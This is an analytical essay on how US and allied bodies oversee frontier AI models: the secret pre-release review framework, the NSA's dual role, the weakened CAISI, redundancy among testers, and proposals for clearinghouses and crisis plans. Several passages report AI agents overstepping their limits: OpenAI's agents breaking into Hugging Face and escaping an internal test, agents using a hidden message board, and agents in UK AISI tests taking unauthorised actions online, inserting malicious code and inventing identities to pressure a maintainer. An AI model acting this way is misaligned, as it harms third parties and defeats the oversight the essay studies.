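Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter of October 30, which came with an index of the withheld records. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and released none. One was the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another was a May draft of the executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to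 national security", although in August an official had called the framework unclassified. It also relied on commercial confidentiality and on the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards. The index does not show how officials chose the partners or whether anyone had completed a full 30-day review.

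### The NSA as judge and customer

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not say which companies were taking part, or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. He also did not explain what kind of access he meant, which could mean using a model through a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or receiving one for security testing.

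The agency wants these models for its own work as well as for testing. On June 5 Trump signed a separate memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

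That experience should help the NSA judge how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands. It also gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, or to put its own early access ahead of a wider warning. During the June export controls, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, so a Commerce Department order interrupted work at the agency that was supposed to lead the government's testing of models' hacking ability.

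### CAISI without its public reports

CAISI had tested models for years under agreements with developers, but the executive order left it with a minor role. Agencies had to consult its parent, NIST, about the design of the tests but not about whether a particular model was covered.

Reports in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings worried Ted Budd, a Republican senator. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to the national cyber director and the science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the NSA and CAISI work together. He also wanted CAISI to keep publishing as far as possible, and mentioned its studies of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which American businesses could use to decide what to avoid.

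Those studies matter more now because the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering including them. As long as these models are excluded and CAISI publishes nothing, a hospital choosing a Chinese open-weight model gets no help from the framework or CAISI.

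By the autumn the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 8 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

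CAISSI is in a poor position to resist pressure. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that officials might change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

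The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his scientific advisers. He had announced the force in October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had ordered the executive branch to use it.

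Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. The force could become the single office in charge that the review process lacks, or just one more office for developers to deal with. As director of national intelligence, Clayton already has to negotiate with departments he does not control, and he may well have the same difficulty with the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

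### Reasons for secrecy and central control

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on them, and hostile governments might learn what American officials can and cannot detect. The names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Publishing the names could also help thieves find a powerful model that isn't on the market yet.

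Putting one official in charge of the threshold has advantages too. A developer does not have to satisfy three agencies with three definitions of a dangerous model, and no agency can assume another has made the decision. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that neither CAISI nor a private evaluator is likely to know.

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has defended keeping the arrangement informal. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) quotes him as saying that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" that would let the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. He exaggerates, but he has a point about speed, since European regulators were still working on their Grok case in December.

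However, most of these arguments concern the tests, the threshold and the partners' names, and are much weaker as reasons to hide seven pages of procedure. Knowing the rules for logging access wouldn't help a company train its model to pass the tests, and even a flexible process works better when the people involved can read its rules. Semafor suggested that there might be little to hide yet because the science of testing AI is about as young as aviation was in the 1920s. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm, and other researchers could help improve it.

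### Who is left guessing

Even some of the companies do not know the rules. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms absent from the August briefing would stay out of the process because they knew too little about it. Those could be the firms the government knows least about.

Allies are in a similar position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. UK AISI made some of the most worrying progress against Fable's safeguards, but it may not know whether the NSA is running the same attacks on the next model. If the two agencies do not share their plans, they may spend the last weeks before a release duplicating work.

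After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and other outside evaluators studied how it had happened. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), they could not know whether the government's review looked for that kind of behaviour, or whether the precautions they recommended would duplicate or conflict with secret federal requirements. State legislators writing their own AI laws have the same difficulty. Protect Democracy was arguing for the release of documents, so it had reason to stress the harm, but the confusion it describes follows fairly directly from the secrecy.

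The framework might not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test and the reviewers want to see models that are almost ready for release. Axios also reported that the framework's final version had no process for publicly disclosing incidents caused by unreleased models.

On August 4, the day officials presented the framework to companies, UK AISI published results on a closely related danger. According to Nextgov, AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Any evaluator could read these results and check its own tests for the same fault, but most evaluators will never hear about it if the NSA has seen something similar.

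People who want stricter AI rules and people who want fewer both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, proposed moving the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

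Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could approve one developer's customers within days and keep another's waiting for weeks, and outsiders could not tell whether security was the reason. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public has particular cause for suspicion because the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how it could use their technology. Nobody has shown that officials have approved or refused trusted partners for political reasons. But favouritism is usually detected through published criteria or an independent body with access to the decisions, and there is no public sign that the framework has either.

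### Separate assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026, focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so if the tests are faulty, no qualified outsider can notice.

The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres to assess developers' models. These centres are private or university organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and resources, though the existing contracts should limit both.

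These centres could catch technical mistakes, but they would help less against political pressure. They depend on the government for their work, and Carnegie Mellon's institute has already helped build GOLD EAGLE. An official who wanted a particular answer could not easily change a laboratory's measurements, but could ignore them, and the public would not find out.

The organisation also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. One rule might make any operator of a large power grid eligible if it met certain security standards. Officials could publish that rule without naming any partner or revealing the threshold, and an electricity company that failed to get access would at least know what to fix. The October 30 letter was not a reply to these proposals, but it gives little reason to expect such openness. Three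 weeks after the proposals came out, the government was still withholding every page it had found.

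## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the cases involved more than one coordination failure. The table lists the main ones.

| Case | Type of failure | Who held the missing information | Why it did not move | Reform | Cost of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | Blind spot: scattered evidence | NSA and CIA | No clear duty to share it; a misunderstood "wall" | Looser legal limits; a director of national intelligence; the NCTC | Less protection against misuse of intelligence warrants; wider access, which made the 2010 leak easier |
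| 2009 airliner bomb | Blind spot: no agency owned the lead | CIA and NCTC, which could already search it | Nobody had the job of following up minor leads | Pursuit Group; looser watchlisting | A No Fly List about twice as long |
| The CIA's extremist forum | Interference | Nobody; the agencies had discussed it | It did move, but they disagreed about what mattered more | Rules for consultation and appeals | Delays to military operations |
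| First NPD case | Interference | 17 German intelligence offices | They were protecting informants | No informants among the party's leaders during a case | More than four years without sources at the top |
| Fast and Furious | Blind spot: each agency expected another to act | DEA and FBI | The DEA shared much of it, but the ATF did not use it | Quarterly meetings of agency heads | Senior officials' time |
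| Institutes and outside evaluators | Duplication | Developers and other testers | Trade secrets and non-disclosure terms | Joint exercises; a common guide to testing | Shared methods can spread shared errors |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Duplication; gaps between laws | The companies and each regulator | Separate laws and limits on sharing files | One EU office for AI on large platforms | National authorities depend on that office |
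| Recall of Claude Fable 5 | Interference; unshared evidence | Amazon and US officials | No agreed channel for jailbreak reports | Prompt reporting to the government; a draft severity scale | Staff on call around the clock; a scale written by the companies it judges |
| Hugging Face break-in | Blind spot: scattered evidence | OpenAI's own staff and Hugging Face | Warnings did not reach OpenAI's leaders; neither company knew it shared a case | A rule for pausing tests after severe alerts | False alarms will interrupt some tests |
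| US testing framework | Duplication of test plans | Several federal agencies | Each was making its own plans | One voluntary process with classified tests | Outsiders cannot check it or plan around it |

Secrecy explains less of these failures than one might expect. In 2009 the analysts already had access to the important reports, in 2008 the CIA told the other agencies what it stood to lose, and in Arizona the DEA shared much of what it knew. These agencies needed someone responsible for acting on the information, or a way to settle a disagreement.

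Several of the reforms also replaced one risk with another. One way to try to avoid this is to leave the existing bodies unchanged and add another to catch what they miss. This helps more if the new body makes different mistakes from the existing ones.

### When overlap makes oversight safer

Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended overlapping government agencies in 1969, when reformers tended to treat overlap as waste. He had been on an airliner that landed safely after an emergency. The pilot told him afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder, but he had compensated with other features of the plane. An airliner is reliable, Landau wrote, because it is "a very redundant system". He thought the same could be true of governments, because agencies with overlapping duties can make up for each other's failures. A reformer who removes every overlap may therefore also remove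 the margin of safety.

This works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose three teams test Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and each finds 70 percent of its serious flaws. If one team's misses have nothing to do with another's, the share that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose that 15 percent of Heron's flaws are of a kind that no team tests for, such as dangerous advice in Swahili. Each team still finds 70 percent of all flaws, so it must find about 82 percent of those it does test for (0.70 ÷ 0.85). Of the flaws they test for, the three teams together miss about 0.5 percent of all flaws. They also miss the untested 15 percent, which brings the total to about 15.5 percent, nearly six times as many as before. Each team's own success rate is the same in both examples, so nobody would spot the problem by checking the teams one at a time.

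A fourth team with the same habits would reduce the share of missed flaws only to about 15.1 percent. A fourth team that tested only Swahili, and found 70 percent of the flaws there, would reduce it to about 5 percent. When a government sets up a new institute, what it tests may matter more than how well it does the usual tests.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, examined the weaknesses of redundancy in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. He warned that one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and that any extra guard might help a thief. People may also work less hard when they know others are on duty, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks.

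AI testers can fail for the same reasons. They may all rely on a benchmark with faulty marking, as users of SWE-bench Verified did, or the developer may withhold the same logs from all of them. They may also share the limits of existing test methods. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessors can bring a wider range of approaches, but tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build. Institutes in different countries with different funders can still miss the same danger if nobody has worked out how to test for it.

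Testers who relax because they trust each other could do as much damage. If each of the three teams finds only 50 percent of the flaws, together they miss 12.5 percent, while two careful teams would miss 9 percent. If each finds only about a third, together they do no better than one careful team. In the clearest example of this behaviour, ATF agents in Dallas left two gun traffickers alone because they were waiting for the DEA. There is no public evidence in the AI cases that institutes tested less thoroughly because others were testing too, although outsiders would find this hard to detect.

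Adding overseers also produces more false alarms if any one of them can take a product off the market. Suppose three bodies each wrongly reject 5 percent of safe models, independently. Together they will stop about 14 percent of safe models. Landau's argument is therefore a stronger case for having several bodies look for problems than for giving each of them a veto. On the evidence published so far, the recall of Fable may have been this kind of false alarm.

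### Three reports, or one report three times

Officials face a similar problem when warnings arrive. An official might think there is a 1 percent chance that Heron could help someone attack a city's water supply. Then a tester sends a worrying report, and such reports are five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 1 percent chance is odds of 1 to 99. The report multiplies the first number by five, which gives 5 to 99, or about 5 percent. Two more reports of the same strength, from testers who worked independently, each multiply it by five again, which gives 125 to 99, or about 56 percent. The official might order more tests at 5 percent, but most people would want the model withdrawn at 56 percent.

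But if all three reports repeat one tester's finding, the official learns nothing from the second and third, and the probability is still about 5 percent. An official who mistakes them for separate findings will overestimate it more than elevenfold.

In the Fable recall, at least five other companies called officials around the time that Amazon did. Their calls could have been strong evidence if they had tested Fable themselves, but added almost nothing if they had only heard about Amazon's finding. Nobody has published what they said. Each original finding could be given a reference number that everyone who passes it on would quote. Officials could then count findings instead of calls, without needing to know the original source.

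Overseers can also make the opposite mistake. A lead with a 5 percent chance of being right will get little attention if thousands of others also need review. Before the 2009 attack, nobody combined the separate reports into a stronger lead.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether two findings are independent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that independent scholars cannot verify the US testing process because its framework is hidden. An outside evaluator that finds a flaw in Heron likewise cannot know whether it has confirmed the government's result by a different method or repeated the same test.

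### Matching the remedy to the failure

A pointer index helps when bodies are working on the same target without knowing it, as OpenAI and Hugging Face were in July, but not when everyone already knows about the conflict, as with the CIA's forum.

When everyone knows about a risk and nobody acts, the better remedy is a named lead body. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models, describes two ways to organise that vetting in the United States. Congress could send it all through CAISI, or it could license private auditors called independent verification organisations, as draft bills by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do.

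CAISI would give companies one place to send a warning, but relying on one lead body also creates a single point of failure, and CAISI has had trouble staying independent of the White House. Several licensed auditors would spread that risk, but developers might pick the most lenient if they could choose among them. Private auditors may also lack classified information that, Third Way notes, could affect whether a model is safe to release.

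A clearinghouse is more ambitious than an index because its staff read the reports. They can merge ten reports of the same software flaw, and they might make the connection in the earlier waterworks example, which an index of names would miss. But looking for such connections has to be someone's job, and it was not the job of the analysts of 2009. Given the security it needs, a clearinghouse makes most sense where many bodies send similar reports.

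A shared severity scale helps when people agree on the facts but describe them differently. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that the standard categories in nuclear regulators' scale let different organisations interpret an incident quickly, without arguing about terms during a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published the manual for that scale, whereas AI companies wrote the main draft scale for jailbreaks, which gives governments a reason to distrust it. Even with a trusted scale, people would still have to decide how to weigh an intelligence source against soldiers' lives.

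Joint testing is most useful when skills are scarce, as in the international network's tests in ten languages, or when nobody can compare the results of separate tests. It also makes the teams somewhat less independent, because teams that design a test together will probably overlook the same things.

Mutual acceptance of results, where a regulator accepts another body's test instead of demanding its own, saves the most work. The American law on reporting cyber incidents already includes a version of this for companies that have reported to another agency.

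Accepting someone else's test requires knowing who ran it and how. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the companies' safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both follow the accord even if their assessments differed greatly in quality, and an auditor might have helped design the safeguards it was checking.

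Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements. Her objection is still a serious obstacle to mutual acceptance, because a regulator in Dublin or London could not responsibly rely on a report from an assessor it knew so little about.

Mutual acceptance also lets more flaws through. If three regulators all accept one team's test of Heron, they miss 30 percent of the flaws, rather than the 2.7 percent calculated earlier for three independent tests. This may be fine for routine paperwork and modest risks, but not for the dangers that would do the most harm.

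### Who chooses and pays the assessors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh offer one answer to Desai's objection. They note that AI companies either test their own products or choose the firms that do, whereas car buyers rely on independent crash tests.

Their clearinghouse would be a federal body with direct oversight of auditing firms. It would do more than pass on reports:

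- accredit auditors against minimum standards
- collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and use the money to support auditors
- decide which auditor examines which company

Heron's developer would pay into the scheme, and the clearinghouse would send an auditor the developer had not picked. That auditor could criticise Heron with less fear of losing its next job. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a related case for separate funding. Many assessors are small, so depending on money from the companies whose products they evaluate is risky for them.

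The proposal does not call for the government to carry out all the audits itself, partly out of concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That concern applies to the proposal too, because officials who can pressure an agency that tests models can also pressure one that assigns testers. The fees would also be voluntary, and the companies most in need of an audit may be the least likely to sign up.

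Accreditation creates another risk, since auditors who must all meet the same standard may start to use the same tests. The clearinghouse could counter this when it assigns work. If no language specialist had examined Heron, the clearinghouse could send one next, whereas a developer might go back to an auditor it already knew. This is probably the most useful part of the plan for coordination, although its authors emphasise conflicts of interest.

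### Plans filed before a crisis

Knowing how dangerous a model is does not determine how anyone will respond. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone would benefit from better preparation, but each organisation would have to pay for its own, so they all tend to prepare too little.

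The paper cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid an imaginary climate catastrophe. When they did not know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Mengesha thinks that uncertainty about other people's responses explains this and that AI has the same problem.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of possible crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts. It could share the full plans only with the organisations concerned.

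The Fable recall illustrates how this could work. Suppose the scenario had been "another company reports a jailbreak of a model already on the market". Anthropic might have filed a plan to examine the evidence before deciding whether to withdraw the model, while the Commerce Department might have filed one to demand withdrawal before discussing the evidence. Anyone who read both plans would have seen the conflict months before June 12, early enough to agree on, say, a short pause in return for the evidence.

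Filing a plan costs much less than building a new agency, but organisations may promise things they cannot or will not do. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies post bonds they would forfeit if they failed to act. Mengesha also acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that powerful members could steer it, and that having many plans on file might give people false confidence. Regular exercises would help show which plans people could rely on.

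Choosing good scenarios may be more feasible than it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, a model escapes its developer's control without making itself more capable, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are more pessimistic about cooperation before a disaster. Writing for Chatham House, a British policy institute, they argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international bodies and the power of private companies make global agreement close to impossible for now. They want governments to have agreements drafted in case a crisis changes this.

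One comparison of earlier crises argues that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting reforms because it hurt all the major powers, institutions already existed to respond, people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and someone had the authority to act. The COVID-19 pandemic had the necessary scale but not these conditions. Governments disputed its origins and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

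By this standard, the AI incidents of 2026 were unlikely to produce an international agreement. The two sides still dispute basic facts about the Fable recall. The facts of the Hugging Face break-in are clearer, but most of the harm fell on one company.

The paper's more practical recommendations include:

- formal crisis duties for the government testing institutes, with money to match
- private emergency channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow
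- joint investigations, so that allied governments can agree on who or what caused an incident
- rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries' institutes

An emergency channel would not have helped Britain much in June, because the British government did reach Washington, which refused its request. A rapid-response team looks more promising, since experts who had already tested several companies' agents might have recognised Hugging Face's attackers sooner than the company's own staff could.

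The institutes would need to be stronger first. The American centre has an acting director and a small budget, and it has stopped publishing its research. Wilkinson and colleagues say governments would have to protect the institutes' funding and political legitimacy, but this condition is harder to meet than it may have seemed when they published in March.

### A simulated market for AI tests

Researchers can't rerun 2026 with different institutions, so they have started to build simulations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, a tester, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month.

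Every company had true abilities in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety. The other participants saw public test scores instead of these abilities. Companies decided what to invest in, customers chose products, funders handed out money and the regulator reacted to incidents. Language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

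The researchers wanted to know what happens when a tester keeps its tests private. For each of 13 tests, they measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs best matched that test. A large positive gap meant that the score overstated how well the model served those customers.

In the runs with language models, switching from public to private tests shrank the gap on ten tests and widened it on the three that covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten pairs of runs. In the fixed-rule version, the gap moved in the same direction as in the language-model runs on 12 of the 13 tests.

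The three gaps widened because of how the researchers modelled privacy. They assumed that a private test measures a slightly different mix of skills from the one its public description suggests. The simulated clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, which the companies had become better at because most tests rewarded it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its overall score is 60.5 on a test where knowledge is 65 percent of the mark and reasoning is 35 percent. If the two have equal weight in the private version, the same model scores 65, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

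When the researchers kept the mix of skills the same and changed only the privacy of the questions, the consistent pattern disappeared. Adding a test of specialist knowledge at the start also stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the fixed-rule runs. The harm therefore came from private questions that had drifted away from what the test was supposed to measure, not from secrecy itself. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing this drift because they could not see the questions.

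Real testers are also keeping more material private. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The simulation suggests that NIST should have someone outside the project check that the data test the skills NIST says it is measuring. A partner institute such as UK AISI could do this without publishing any of the questions.

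The researchers call their simulation a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, and they chose many of its numbers themselves. The simulation also has only one tester, one regulator and one jurisdiction, so it cannot show whether several overseers do better when they coordinate. The code is public, and adding a second regulator would be a natural next experiment.

### Where the comparison with intelligence agencies breaks down

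The intelligence and police cases are still the richest source of evidence about several overseers. They differ from the AI cases in three important ways.

An AI developer is both an overseer and one of the parties being overseen. The CIA mishandled what it knew about the September 11 hijackers, but it had no commercial interest in them. The OpenAI employees who saw agents using a hidden message board worked for the company whose tests they might have had to stop. Developers also decide much of what others can learn, as when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence or X left Grok out of its risk reports. If a developer has good reasons not to share information, telling it to share more, as inquiries told the CIA and the FBI, will not be enough, and outsiders will also need some way to look for themselves.

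The German case is closest to that of an AI developer, but the intelligence offices could solve their problem by withdrawing their informants. A developer cannot withdraw in the same way because nobody else knows its model as well or can repair it.

The cases also differ in jurisdiction. Most of the agencies in the American cases worked under one body of law, which Congress could change, as it did when it loosened the rules behind the wall within two months of the attacks. No single legislature can change the rules for Ofcom, the EU's AI Office and CAISI together. Even a simple pointer index is sensitive across borders, because developers may deny access to a testing institute whose entries could alert a foreign regulator.

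Finally, the overseers of AI have no common superior. Within two weeks of the 2009 attack, President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to assign responsibility for every serious lead. Nobody can give that order to all of METR, the NSA and the Irish data protection authority. As Mengesha puts it, no single actor has authority or control across all the areas involved. A Pursuit Group or a director of national intelligence therefore has no international equivalent. Arrangements that depend on agreement, such as an index or a contract for joint tests, are easier to copy.

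A common superior does not guarantee coordination. The White House had authority over both the Commerce Department and the NSA in June, yet the export controls still interrupted the NSA's work. A superior can also be the shared cause of failure that Sagan warned about, if the same officials can silence every agency at once.

The German case suggests another way to get independent bodies to cooperate, which is to control something they want. Germany's constitutional court could insist on proof that the informants had gone, even though it did not run the intelligence offices, because only it could grant the ban that the offices and their governments wanted. The EU might use access to its market in a similar way, for example by requiring developers to let evaluators share their findings with each other. This would work only while developers valued access more than keeping the findings private.

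The intelligence cases apply most directly inside a single company or government. OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May and June closely resembles the CIA's handling of the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight. In each case, several people in the same organisation had the warning, but it did not reach anyone who would act on it. The Justice Department inspector general's modest remedies for the FBI, such as writing down who must pass on which information, would suit OpenAI with little change.
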